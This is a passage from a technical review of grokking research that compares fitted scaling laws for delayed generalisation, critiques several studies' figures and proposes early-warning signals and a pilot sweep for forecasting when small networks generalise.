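Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so ordinary linear regression finds the exponents. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time (R² = 0.73). Adding terms for the task and for each pair of settings raises this to 82%.

| Setting | Exponent and standard error | Speed-up from doubling it | Increase that halves the time | Speed-up across the whole sweep |
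|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | −0.27 ± 0.10 | 1.2 times | 13-fold | 1.5 times |
| Training fraction | −2.04 ± 0.12 | 4.1 times | 1.4-fold | 11 times |
| Learning rate | −0.50 ± 0.04 | 1.4 times | 4-fold | 5.5 times |
| Weight decay | −0.64 ± 0.05 | 1.6 times | 3-fold | 8.8 times |

Over the ranges in the sweep, the training fraction and weight decay had effects of similar size on the training time, and weight decay had the stronger rank correlation with it. Kataria's conclusion that data matters most is true for a given percentage change, but an experimenter can change weight decay 30-fold, while the training fraction can't exceed 100%.

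Wider networks generalise in fewer steps, but the number of arithmetic operations per step grows roughly as the square of the width. The total therefore grows as width^1.73, so doubling the width takes about 3.3 times as much computation. The narrowest network that still generalises reliably needs the least computation. Kataria also derives a "compute-optimal" width that grows with the compute budget, but this is only the width at which generalising would use up the whole budget. The formula for total computation also leaves out the number of training examples, although a full-batch step processes all of them. With that number included, doubling the data roughly halves the total computation instead of quartering it.

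The effect of size is much larger in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, where training time scaled as the number of weights to the power −1.11, than in Kataria's sweep, where the equivalent exponent is only about −0.17. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* used transformers with widths from 10 to 1,000. Its smallest networks were very slow, which probably steepens the fit because the exponent is an average over the whole range of the sweep.

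### How accurate the forecasts are

Kataria tested the version with pairwise terms by leaving out every run at one value of a setting, fitting the rest, and forecasting the missing runs. Depending on the setting, the median error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the worst tenth of forecasts were off by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4. Repeated runs with different seeds typically varied by only about 8%, so most of the error comes from the formula rather than chance.

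The law gives only ratios, so predicting a number of steps requires at least one measured time, although Kataria's conference abstract, *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, says the law lets people set training budgets "without pilot runs". Three of the addition configurations that Kataria repeated with five seeds can each supply a measured time. Scaled to the reference settings and a width of 128, these times give forecasts of 6,400, 6,500 and 8,200 steps. 575-lab's reference run took 10,017 steps. The forecasts are respectably close for a formula fitted to a different kind of network, though agreement in a single comparison could be luck.

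### Learning rate and weight decay

The norm-decay law predicts an exponent of −1 for both the learning rate and the weight decay. Kataria's exponents, −0.50 and −0.64, differ from −1 by much more than their errors. Measurements on one-layer transformers are closer to −1. At modulus 53, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports an exponent of −1.02 for weight decay. In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, Wang (2026) trained transformers with AdamW at modulus 97. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.003 cut the average time from 6,750 steps to 838, which gives an exponent of about −0.9.

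The pairwise terms may explain why Kataria's exponents are smaller. If the logarithms are natural and centred on their means, which is the only reading that gives sensible values, the weight-decay exponent is about −0.88 with 30% of the pairs in the training set and −0.43 with 97%. The corresponding learning-rate exponents are −0.82 and −0.23. With nearly all the pairs in the training set, a network generalises almost as soon as it fits them, so there is hardly any delay for weight decay to shorten. The pooled exponents mix these fast runs with runs where generalisation came well after fitting, so a forecaster interested in long delays should expect values nearer −1.

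Kataria describes the effects of some of these terms backwards. The paper states that higher learning rates help more when data is plentiful, but a positive coefficient on the learning rate and data pair means they help less in that case.

### Less data: a factor of 1.45 or a factor of 6

The forecasts differ most on the effect of the training fraction. In Kataria's formula, going from 30% to 25% of the pairs multiplies the training time by 1.45, or by about 1.6 with the pairwise terms at the reference settings. The rule that Power and colleagues found on S5 gives a factor between 5.4 and 7.6.

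Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, also fitted power laws, using two-layer transformers and a learning rate of 0.0001. For addition modulo 97, the training time was a constant of about 1,440 steps plus a term proportional to the training fraction to the power −7.73, which gives a factor of 3.3. For S5, the exponent was −1.18, which gives a factor of 1.24. The two groups got very different results on the same task with networks of the same size, so the task and architecture can't fully explain the difference.

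The range of the data probably matters more. Kataria's lowest training fraction was 30% and the next was 50%, so the sweep doesn't cover the 25–30% region that Power and colleagues described. In the table below, three of these laws start from 10,000 steps at 30% of the pairs. The last column gives results for the reference network or a nearly identical one.

| Training fraction | Kataria's power law | Steeper power law (Notsawo and colleagues, addition) | Exponential law (1.45 times per point) | Measured at modulus 113 |
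|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| 25% | 14,500 | 33,000 | 64,000 | |
| 20% | 23,000 | 173,000 | 411,000 | More than 40,000 |
| 12% | 65,000 | 8.8 million | 8 million | About 18 million (one run) |

Kataria's exponent predicts poorly below the range of the sweep and is off by a factor of nearly 300 at 12%. The steep power law and the exponential both come within about a factor of two there, even though they are different kinds of formula. For forecasting, measuring the slope close to the fraction of interest matters more than choosing the right kind of curve.

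A power law also can't represent a data threshold like the one in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, because it gives a finite training time for any training set larger than zero. Far above the threshold, though, a curve that diverges there looks much like a power law. If the time grows as the inverse square of the distance to a threshold at 20% of the pairs, the apparent exponent is −2.6 between 97% and 70%, −4.3 between 50% and 30%, and −14 between 25% and 22%. A sweep that stops at 30% would miss most of this steepening, and leaving out failed runs would hide more of it.

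At the other end, the time can't fall below what the network needs to learn anything at all. In the modular addition runs of *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, the network took about 3,500 steps to generalise with the smallest training set that worked, and it never generalised with less data. With plenty of data it took about 500 steps, the same as memorising. A single exponent fitted to the whole range would not describe either end.

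On some tasks, extra data slows generalisation. Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, trained small transformers to fill in the score table that biologists use to align two DNA sequences. The networks reached high accuracy in the fewest steps with a medium-sized training set, and larger sets took longer. On three-digit multiplication, the number of steps plateaued as the training set grew, rather than rising.

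It also matters whether the formula uses the number of examples or the share of the table. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* separated the two for networks trained on half of the pairs, where a larger modulus brings more examples and a shorter delay. At modulus 31, adding copies of the task or extra symbols for the same numbers enlarged the training set but left the delay close to its usual value. The shorter delays at larger moduli therefore don't come simply from having more examples, and a data exponent measured at one modulus shouldn't be used to forecast the delay at another.

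### The claimed boundary at weight decay 1

Kataria conjectures that there is a critical weight decay of about 1, below which the memorised solution is stable and more training doesn't help. In the sweep, nearly all runs generalised at weight decays of 1 and above, while fewer than 60% did at 0.1. But if the memorised solution were stable at 0.1, none of those runs should have generalised. Among the ten configurations that Kataria repeated, six had a weight decay below 1, and all six generalised with every seed. One of these, with a weight decay of 0.1, took about 13,000 steps. The only repeated configuration with a failed seed had a weight decay of 3.

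The step budget explains the pattern better. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) allowed 400,000 steps, and all three of its transformers with a weight decay of 0.1 generalised, after an average delay of about 203,000 steps. Most runs that slow would have counted as failures under Kataria's limit of 150,000. The boundary is a practical guide for that budget, but it isn't evidence that weaker decay permanently prevents generalisation.

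### Depth, architecture and activation

Kataria's formula has no terms for the network's design. Manir and Rupa varied depth, architecture and activation function (the function that each hidden unit applies) on addition modulo 97, always training on the same 20% of the pairs. They used AdamW for transformers and gradient descent with momentum for networks without attention, usually with three to five seeds.

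With two hidden layers, four of five networks generalised, after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps. With four layers, none did. With eight layers, three of five did, but the eight-layer networks were also twice as wide and had shortcut connections and normalisation layers to stabilise training. Four-layer networks generalised every time when Manir and Rupa doubled the width, tripled the learning rate and cut the weight decay to a quarter, so having four layers does not in itself prevent generalisation.

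The activation function had a large effect, which depended on the other settings. In the wide four-layer networks, the average delay was 45,600 steps with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and 196,800 with ReLU. In the narrower networks with stronger decay, two of five ReLU networks generalised but no GELU network did. A fit that treats the activation function as a fixed multiplier would be wrong for these narrower networks.

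The norm-decay law also does not explain a difference in training time between the GELU and ReLU networks. In one run each, with the same learning rate, weight decay and starting norm, they generalised at nearly the same norm, but the ReLU network took 3.3 times as long.

For weight decay, the four-layer networks first followed the law closely and then broke it.

| Weight decay (gradient descent) | Runs that generalised | Average delay |
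|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,300 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,300 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | |

From 0.0001 to 0.001 the exponent is −0.94. Extending that line to 0.002 gives a delay of about 13,000 steps, but at that value the networks could not even fit their training set, an abrupt failure that the successful runs gave no sign of.

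The transformers' average delay fell about as the law predicts as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 0.5, then varied without a trend from 0.5 to 5. Manir and Rupa name 5 as the best value because three runs there averaged 24,000 steps. When they repeated that setting with five seeds, the average was 50,800 steps, the same as their five-seed average at a weight decay of 1. With this much variation between runs, three seeds are too few to identify the best weight decay.

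They also report that transformers need 5,000 times as much weight decay as the other networks. Most of that ratio comes from how the two optimisers apply the decay. AdamW shrinks the weights directly, whereas gradient descent with momentum usually adds the decay to the gradient, where momentum multiplies its effect. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) measured this in a simple model with a momentum of 0.95. With the same learning rate and weight decay, the slow part of training ran about 20 times faster when the decay was added to the gradient. If Manir and Rupa's gradient descent worked this way, the shrinkage per step at their two best weight-decay values differs by a factor of only about 17.

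### Changing only the optimiser

AdamW scales each weight's step separately, but a layer's gradient is a matrix, and some directions in it are far stronger than others. Training moves quickly along the strong directions and slowly along the weak ones. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) argues that the slow directions delay generalisation. In its toy model, one input has variance 1 and another has a small variance ε. Plain gradient descent takes about 1/(ηε) steps to correct a large error in the weight on the second input, where η is the learning rate. This is 10,000 steps when η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. Training at the same speed along all directions removes ε from the formula and reduces the number to about 10 steps.

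For real networks, their method keeps the directions of each gradient matrix but sets all their strengths to one. Two-layer networks trained this way generalised on modular addition and multiplication after only a few epochs. The comparison was with plain gradient descent, so it doesn't show how much the method improves on AdamW. The method also needs a matrix decomposition that takes a lot of compute, although an approximate one works.

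The Muon optimiser applies a similar step to its running average of past gradients. Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, found that it reduced the average generalisation time over several tasks from 153 epochs with AdamW to 103. They used at least half of the examples for training, so the delays were already short. Wang then switched the parts of Muon on and off, with 40% of the pairs at modulus 97, and found that equalising the directions produces the speed-up. AdamW took 2,372 steps on average, Muon 1,856, and equalising alone 1,744.

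The gain depends on the other settings. It disappeared at a learning rate of 0.003, and on subtraction standard Muon was slower than AdamW. It also depends on the measure. Many of Wang's AdamW networks reached 95% held-out accuracy, fell back, and recovered later. If training time is counted up to the point after which accuracy stayed above 95%, AdamW took 4,488 steps and Muon still took 1,856. In a separate sweep, AdamW's time by this stricter measure was between 6,000 and 8,000 steps at all three learning rates, so the exponent shrinks from −0.9 to about zero.

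Newer variants of Muon may have much larger effects. In *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026), a variant that also uses the curvature of the loss generalised in 290 steps at modulus 103 and 220 at modulus 107, compared with 2,320 and 4,520 for ordinary Muon. These are single runs, and ordinary Muon's times differ by a factor of two between these neighbouring moduli, but a 20-fold gain would exceed the effect of any one setting in Kataria's sweep. A fit made with one optimiser therefore needs to be redone for another.

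### A small pilot sweep

Suppose someone needs the generalisation time for the reference network with 27% of the pairs. Starting from 10,000 steps at 30%, Kataria's power law gives about 12,400 steps and the exponential law about 30,000. A pilot sweep can narrow that gap in an afternoon:

1. Keep the optimiser, the form of weight decay, the batch size and the accuracy measure the same as in the planned run. Batch size is easy to overlook. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, found that the norm at memorisation can first fall and then rise as the learning rate grows relative to the batch size, which no single exponent can describe.
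2. Train five seeds at each of 50%, 40%, 35% and 30% of the pairs. If the planned run also changes the learning rate or weight decay, add two more values of each at 30%. That makes at most 40 runs, or about two and a half hours on one graphics card at 40,000 steps each.
3. Fit the logarithm of the time with both a power law and an exponential in the training fraction, counting unfinished runs as censored.
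4. Hide the runs at 30%, refit, and forecast them. The error is the one to quote with the forecast, since the planned run also lies just beyond the last measured point.

The slope between neighbouring fractions shows which way the fit is likely to err. Under a power law this slope, the exponent, stays constant as the data shrinks. Under an exponential law it gets smaller, and near a threshold it grows. If it grows as the data shrinks, a forecast below the last measured fraction will probably be too low. Times that have levelled off near the memorisation time should stay out of the fit, because they lower every exponent.

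In sweeps of weight decay or the learning rate, training accuracy that rises late or falls back suggests that a stronger setting may stop the network from learning at all. So does a gap between when a run first reaches the accuracy level and when it stays there. If some seeds at 30% haven't generalised by step 40,000, longer runs at that fraction are a better use of the remaining computer time than a more elaborate formula.

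## Forecasting the transition during a training run

The reference network memorises within a few hundred steps but takes about 10,000 to generalise. Someone watching the run between those two points would want to know whether the network will generalise and, if so, when. The formulas based on the weight norm at memorisation predict when the network will generalise, but they assume that it will.

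Researchers have looked for measurements that change before held-out accuracy does. A useful one changes early and does not change in runs that never generalise. Its usefulness also depends on what the observer has to know. Some measurements need only the training examples, and some need the answers to held-out examples. Others require knowing the algorithm that the network will eventually use, so they cannot be used on a task nobody has solved.

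### Learning behind a flat training loss

Once a network gets every training pair right, the cross-entropy measures only its confidence. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan designed an experiment around this fact, training 20 networks with one hidden layer on 80% of the pairs at modulus 31, using an optimiser related to Muon. Apart from weight decay, the optimiser's steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep changing while the loss is flat.

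Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window chosen before these runs began, every network answered all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by 6.3% to 7.8%. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 22% for the right answer. Over the same window, held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

The training loss can rise during generalisation. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's one-layer transformer at modulus 113, it rose by a median of 33% while held-out accuracy climbed, because a multiplier on the network's scores was slowly shrinking. Without the multiplier, the loss fell by 7–10%. They tuned their settings to get these curves, so the curves are not typical of AdamW runs, but they show that a level or rising training loss is not in itself a reason to stop a run.

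### Fitting a new output layer

A network's hidden units may already hold what it needs to generalise while its output layer still relies on memorised answers. To check this, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan recorded the hidden units' outputs on the training pairs and fitted a new output layer to them by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They tested this layer on the held-out pairs but never put it into the network. The method requires the held-out answers but not the rule behind them.

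In all 20 runs at modulus 31, the new layer first reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500. The networks themselves reached that accuracy between updates 9,631 and 11,665, about 3,100 to 5,200 updates later. Every network in this group generalised, so the experiment cannot measure a false-alarm rate.

In the transformer, the new layer lost its lead and reached 50% accuracy later than the network in all ten runs, by a median of 1,200 updates. Ridge regression gave equal weight to all 56 possible frequencies, although the network's features carried only 7 to 13 of them. Restricting the new layer to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data restored a lead of about 700 updates. But this restriction assumes a solution made of waves, and applying it to the network's own scores gave about the same lead, so the restriction produced the lead and refitting the layer added little.

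### Waves in the weights

For modular addition, the observer can look for the wave-based solution directly. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan averaged each hidden unit's output over all pairs with the same sum, then calculated the share of the unit's variation that these averages explain. At modulus 31, this share rose from about 2% to 12% in the window. There is no obvious threshold for predicting the transition, since even an ideal network whose units square their inputs reaches only 40%.

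Other wave measures change well before the network generalises. In the reference set-up, Nanda and colleagues measured the effect of removing the key frequencies, which began to change at about step 1,400, some 8,000 steps before held-out loss fell. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* cites a measure by Sivasankar (2026) of how well the parts of the wave solution are synchronised. On modular addition, this measure reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before the network generalised.

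*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found waves even earlier, but also in networks that never generalise. Swaroop trained networks with one hidden layer on 30% of the pairs at modulus 97, with AdamW and the reference learning rate and weight decay. He kept only the dominant frequency and the positions of the waves from each hidden unit, then rebuilt each network using perfect waves with those frequencies and positions. At the moment of memorisation, the real networks scored 0% on held-out pairs and the rebuilt ones scored 85%. Networks rebuilt the same way from random weights scored about 1%, so the structure came from training.

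Swaroop then gave some of the training pairs wrong answers, with 15 seeds for each level of noise.

| Wrong training answers | Rebuilt network at memorisation | Real network at the end | Rebuilt network at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 85% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 84% | 55% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 78% | 5% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 68% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

Networks that would end at 100% and at 55% looked almost identical on this test at the point of memorisation. Finding waves therefore doesn't show that a network will come to rely on them. The comparison covers only failures caused by wrong answers, so a network that fails for lack of data might look different.

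### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

Notsawo and colleagues looked for a signal that needs much less computation. They trained transformers on half of the addition pairs at modulus 97, over a grid of learning rates and weight decays. For each combination, they filtered out the slow trend in the training loss over the first 400 steps and calculated the variance of what remained. Across the grid, this variance showed a similar pattern to held-out accuracy at step 10,000. One of their runs memorised in under 300 steps and generalised at about 7,000, so a warning at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps before generalisation.

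Measuring these oscillations requires only the training loss. However, the evidence that they predict generalisation is a resemblance between two maps, which doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. Both maps depend on the learning rate and weight decay, which the observer already knows. A stricter test would compare runs that have the same settings but differ in whether they generalise. Notsawo and colleagues also note that large learning rates increase the oscillations without directly leading to generalisation.

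In one study, the training loss had two low points along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones, and only one of those points also had a low loss on held-out pairs. This fits the idea that a network first settles in a memorising solution and later escapes. However, this method can't forecast the transition during a run, because drawing the line requires the final weights.

### Curvature

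*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) tracks curvature during the run by measuring how much the order of two training steps matters. Two copies of the network start from the current weights. One takes a step on batch A and then on batch B, and the other takes them in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the two step lengths. If each batch's gradient were the same everywhere nearby, the copies would end in the same place and the defect would be zero. Each measurement takes four gradient calculations and uses only training examples.

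The alarm triggers when the defect exceeds both 10 times its initial level and a fixed minimum of 20. In two-layer transformers trained on half of the pairs at modulus 97, it triggered 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation in all 12 runs, which covered four operations. Addition took about 2,900 steps to generalise, so the warning came when roughly a fifth to a half of those steps remained.

On two other operations, including x² + xy + y², held-out accuracy never exceeded 78%. The defect still grew 30- to 50-fold, well above the rule's tenfold threshold, so only the fixed minimum could have prevented a false alarm. Xu concludes that growth in curvature is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation. He also found that artificially increasing the defect did not speed up generalisation on modular arithmetic, and that removing the part of the gradient outside a small set of directions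 prevented generalisation. The second result is weak evidence about curvature, because confining a network to a few directions would hamper almost any learning.

### Spectral measures and the audit

Several proposed signals use the singular values of a weight matrix, which show how strongly it acts along different directions. Xu reports that the two largest singular values of the attention matrices become nearly equal before generalisation. But in a companion paper, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), the top values were already nearly equal at the start of training (1.39, 1.36 and 1.34), so near-equality alone can't be used to predict generalisation.

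The companion paper also tracks the share of weight movement that lies along a single direction. In a task on nested brackets, this share peaked at step 600 and the network generalised at step 2,900. In a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the share was still rising after the network had generalised.

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* examined this timing problem for the effective rank of the embeddings, roughly the number of directions they use. It trained networks without attention at modulus 59 for 200,000 steps, holding each network's weight norm at one of several values. On addition, the networks that generalised fastest had an effective rank of about 50 when accuracy jumped and about 7 at the end of training. Across the norms, the rank took a median of 18,000 steps after the jump to settle, about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. In a transformer,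 the rank at the jump was 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

An alarm set to go off when rank falls to that of a finished network would therefore sound long after the transition. Networks with similar ranks when accuracy jumps can also end up very different. Two neighbouring groups had ranks of 46 and 48 at the jump, but the first stalled at about 99% accuracy and kept a rank of 42, while the second generalised fully and fell to 12.

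The timing depends on the architecture. In a transformer without LayerNorm, like the reference network, 87% of the fall in rank came before generalisation. With LayerNorm, 25% did. A fall in rank might therefore warn of generalisation in one network but not in the other, although this comparison used few seeds. Such patterns can easily disappear when more settings are tested. In the audit's addition experiments, the correlation between the imposed norm and the time at which the rank settled was 0.95 with five norms but 0.29 with nine.

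Other papers also report that the choice of measure matters. *ILDR* (2026) states that the weight norm typically shifts at or after the transition and that spectral measures give little warning. It proposes instead measuring how cleanly the network's internal representations separate the classes. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) switches off random units and measures how much held-out accuracy varies. It reports that this variation rises before the network generalises. Both approaches use the answers to held-out examples.

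### Tests on runs that never generalise

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report the most explicit test of false alarms. At each step, they record the probability that the network gives to the right answer for each of 100 training pairs and summarise the distribution of these probabilities with 19 numbers. They then fit a linear rule for how these numbers change over a short window of training. The rule fits well during steady phases, so a large error suggests that the network's behaviour is changing. An alarm goes off when the error exceeds 10 times the run's usual level in two consecutive windows.

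They tested this on two-layer transformers learning modular addition from 40% of the pairs. Of 17 runs with new seeds, five generalised late and 12 did not generalise. The alarm went off in four of the five, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, and in six of the 12 failures. So 40% of the alarms were right, compared with the 29% of all runs that generalised. A looser rule caught all five runs but gave 11 false alarms, and a stricter one caught two with three false alarms. On another set of seeds, the main rule never went off.

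Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC of about 0.93, meaning that a run that generalised had a higher score than one that didn't in about 93% of pairs. The alarm results can't come from the same ranking, because with two of five caught at three false alarms, the highest possible AUROC is 0.85. The two results probably differ because the ranking ignores whether the score rose before or after generalisation. The runs also came from a sweep over five weight decays, and weight decay alone may separate most successes from failures.

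False alarms are also hard to count. These runs stopped after 6,000 steps, and Notsawo and colleagues stopped a run 1,000 steps after the usual generalisation time for its training fraction. Some of the "failures" might have generalised later, which would make their alarms correct. Networks trained on random answers make a cleaner control. Running a few with the planned settings would show how high a signal can go through memorisation alone.

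| Signal | Lead | Runs that did not generalise | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output layer | 3,100–5,200 updates, but none in a transformer | None among the 20 main runs | Held-out answers |
| Waves in the weights | Present at memorisation | Also present | The algorithm |
| Early oscillations | About 6,600 steps in one run | Compared across settings only | Training loss |
| Curvature | 600–1,600 steps | Grew 30- to 50-fold | Training pairs |
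| Error of a linear rule | Median 1,068 steps | False alarms in 6 of 12 | Training pairs |

### From an alarm to a date

An alarm shows that something has started to change, but lead times vary too much for the observer to predict when the network will generalise.

Xu's companion paper comes closest to a dating formula. Across different learning rates, it finds that slower runs have proportionally longer leads. For the command task, the fitted law is

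lead = 0.149 × (generalisation time)^1.18

The fit has an R² of 0.99, but much of that follows from how the lead is defined. The lead is the generalisation time minus the alarm time, and in slow runs the alarm comes so early that the lead nearly equals the generalisation time. The law also fails for the slowest runs. For the run that generalised at step 115,000, it gives a lead of 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

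Solving the formula for the generalisation step doesn't help either, because an alarm at step 1,500 is consistent with generalisation at about step 4,800 or about step 29,000. Two real runs with the same learning rate both had their alarm at step 1,500 but generalised at steps 4,000 and 16,000. In the bracket task at a learning rate of 0.0001, the run with the earliest alarm (step 1,000) generalised last, at step 44,000, and the run with the latest alarm (step 13,500) generalised first, at step 29,000.

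The refitted output layer has steadier leads, but it doesn't distinguish between runs. It reached 90% at the same recorded update in all 20 networks, although their generalisation times differed by up to 2,000 updates. Adding the average lead to the alarm therefore gives the same predicted generalisation time for every run, which is no better than predicting the average at the start of training.

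When earlier runs with the same settings exist, a forecast based on their average is hard to improve on. In Wang and colleagues' main set of runs, networks with a weight decay of 1 generalised at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361 steps. Someone who knew this could predict the step before training began, with a typical error of about 11%. The alarm would add little, because the 95% confidence interval for its median lead ran from 142 to 2,426 steps.

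Signals are more useful when a run is close to its step limit. Suppose the reference network, trained on 20% of the pairs, has reached step 40,000 without generalising. If a wave measure or a new output layer is still improving, and is well beyond its level in a control run on random answers, that is a reason to continue. A lack of movement is less informative, because Wang and colleagues' alarm missed every network that generalised late on one set of seeds.

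## Whether the estimates carry over to other tasks and larger networks

Almost all the numbers so far come from small networks learning modular arithmetic. Researchers have also studied delayed generalisation on hidden-bit puzzles, film reviews, chains of facts and simulated magnets. Few of these researchers tried to test the formulas, but their settings and results allow several checks.

### Sparse parity

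In sparse parity, the answer depends on whether an odd number of k hidden bits, among n input bits, are ones. With n = 51 and k = 4, the hidden bits could be any of 249,900 sets. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so roughly 18 examples contain enough information to identify the right one. This number grows only as k log n.

Gradient descent needs far more examples than the information-theoretic minimum. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a single ReLU unit whose weights all start equal. When k of the n input bits determine the answer, the first gradient is slightly larger for the weights on those bits than for the others. This difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), while the noise from averaging N random examples shrinks as 1/√N, so telling the two kinds of bit apart takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, ignoring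 logarithms. With n = 51 and k = 4, that is about 133,000 examples, or 7,000 times the minimum. The difficulty comes from the learning method, since solving the task as a set of linear equations takes only about n examples.

Whatever the network, gradient descent with a constant level of noise is known to need a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k. Barak and colleagues prove an upper bound for an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, each taken over a separate block of bits with one relevant bit. For any batch size, this network needs at most about (n/k)^(2k−1) steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 30 bits, k = 3 and a permitted error of 1%, the full formula gives an upper bound of about 20 billion steps.

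In their experiments, 15 kinds of network, including a close relative of the idealised one, solved every task with up to 30 bits and k up to 4 within 100,000 steps. A task counted as solved if at least a fifth of the seeds succeeded at the best learning rate. As with the bounds on examples for modular addition, the theory describes how the number of steps grows but gives no useful estimate of the number itself. The measured times followed a power law in n at first, but the exponent rose for longer inputs, so extrapolating from small cases would underestimate the steps needed for large ones.

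Most of the variation in timing came from the starting weights. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples took similar times. None of a million trials finished far ahead of the rest, whereas some would have in a random search. The useful weights grow gradually while accuracy stays near chance. Barak and colleagues prove that the idealised network spends almost all of its training time with an error above 49%.

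These networks received new examples at every step, so they had nothing to memorise, yet they still took a long time to generalise. The norm-decay law, which already had a mixed record on parity, measures the delay from memorisation, so it can't be applied here. When Barak and colleagues trained on a fixed set instead, they saw the familiar pattern, in which networks failed to generalise on very small sets, generalised late on somewhat larger ones and showed hardly any gap between memorising and generalising on large ones. Weight decay reduced the number of examples needed, unless it was too strong for the network to fit them. The paper gives no formula for these boundaries.

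### Film reviews and magnets

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* deliberately delayed generalisation in a one-layer transformer trained to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The experimenters multiplied the usual starting weights by ten and set weight decay to 0.01. The network had fitted its training reviews by about step 20,000, but its accuracy on held-out reviews stayed near chance (50%) until around step 350,000, when it jumped to about 87%.

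The norm-decay law predicts the delay fairly well here. The learning rate was 0.001, so weight decay alone would take ln 10 / 0.00001, or about 230,000 steps, to remove the extra factor of ten. The measured delay was about 330,000 steps. The calculation uses no fitted constant, but it relies on a guess that the network generalises once its weights are back to their usual starting size. The result also suggests that the enlarged weights caused most of the delay.

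The data threshold carries over less well. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* defines it as the smallest training set with which the network fits its examples and reaches a chosen held-out accuracy. For addition modulo 113, this was about 2,000 pairs (16% of all pairs), and the network generalised after 3,500 steps. The reference network failed to generalise in 40,000 steps with 2,554 pairs, although the two set-ups have the same width, learning rate and weight decay. Smaller differences in design can evidently change the threshold a lot, even on the same task.

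For the film reviews, the paper describes a gradual change and gives no threshold. Accuracy rose from about 67% with little data to about 80% with more. Beyond the critical size, the time to generalise stayed at about 400,000 steps, whereas on modular addition it fell sharply. This would be expected if the time on the reviews depended on how slowly the enlarged weights shrank. On a larger set of 352,000 Yelp reviews, the delay appeared only when the experimenters kept about a tenth of the data. Discarding the rest lowered final accuracy by only about 5%.

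Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, trained a network to sort 8-by-8 grids of spins, a simple physics model of a magnet, into four energy levels. The network had four hidden layers of 48 units and starting weights seven times the usual size. Held-out accuracy stayed near 55% for about 10,000 steps and then rose to 83%, with most of the rise before step 17,000. The delay grew with larger starting weights and shrank with stronger weight decay. There was no delay with ordinary starting weights, and the network never generalised without weight decay.

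These directions match the norm-decay law, but the number of steps doesn't. The learning rate and the weight decay were both 0.0005, so the law predicts that shrinking the weights by a factor of seven would take 7.8 million steps, more than 450 times as long as the network needed. The weights must have shrunk in some other way. The training may have used an optimiser such as plain Adam, which adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales both, so the speed of shrinkage doesn't depend simply on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay.

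*Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher, November 2026) also covers images, but it tests an intervention rather than a forecast. The researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and on arithmetic modulo 113 for up to 20,000 epochs. At a random point after epoch 5,000, they applied Orthograd, which removes the part of the gradient that only rescales the weights. The networks generalised 39 to 77 epochs later on average, so the timing depended largely on when the researchers applied Orthograd.

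Their arithmetic result is hard to interpret. They used 100,000 pairs, 60% of them for training, but modulus 113 allows only 12,769 distinct pairs. If they drew the 100,000 at random with repetition, about 99% of the held-out pairs also appeared in the training set. If they used inputs above 112 to get more pairs, the task was different.

### Chains of facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used a much larger network, with eight layers and about 57 million weights besides the embeddings. They trained it on made-up facts and on combinations of two facts. For example, "Ana's teacher is Ben" and "Ben was born in Lima" combine to give "Ana's teacher was born in Lima". The single facts covered 2,000 people or things, with 20 facts about each. They varied the ratio of combined facts to single facts in the training set.

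With a ratio of 7.2, the network fitted its training set in about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9% of new combinations right. It took about 700,000 steps, 50 times as many, to approach perfect accuracy. With a ratio of 18, it generalised almost as fast as it fitted the data. When Wang and colleagues kept the ratio at 9 and added more people and facts, the number of passes through the data needed to generalise hardly changed. They concluded that generalisation depends on the make-up of the data, not its size, contrary to the idea of a critical dataset size.

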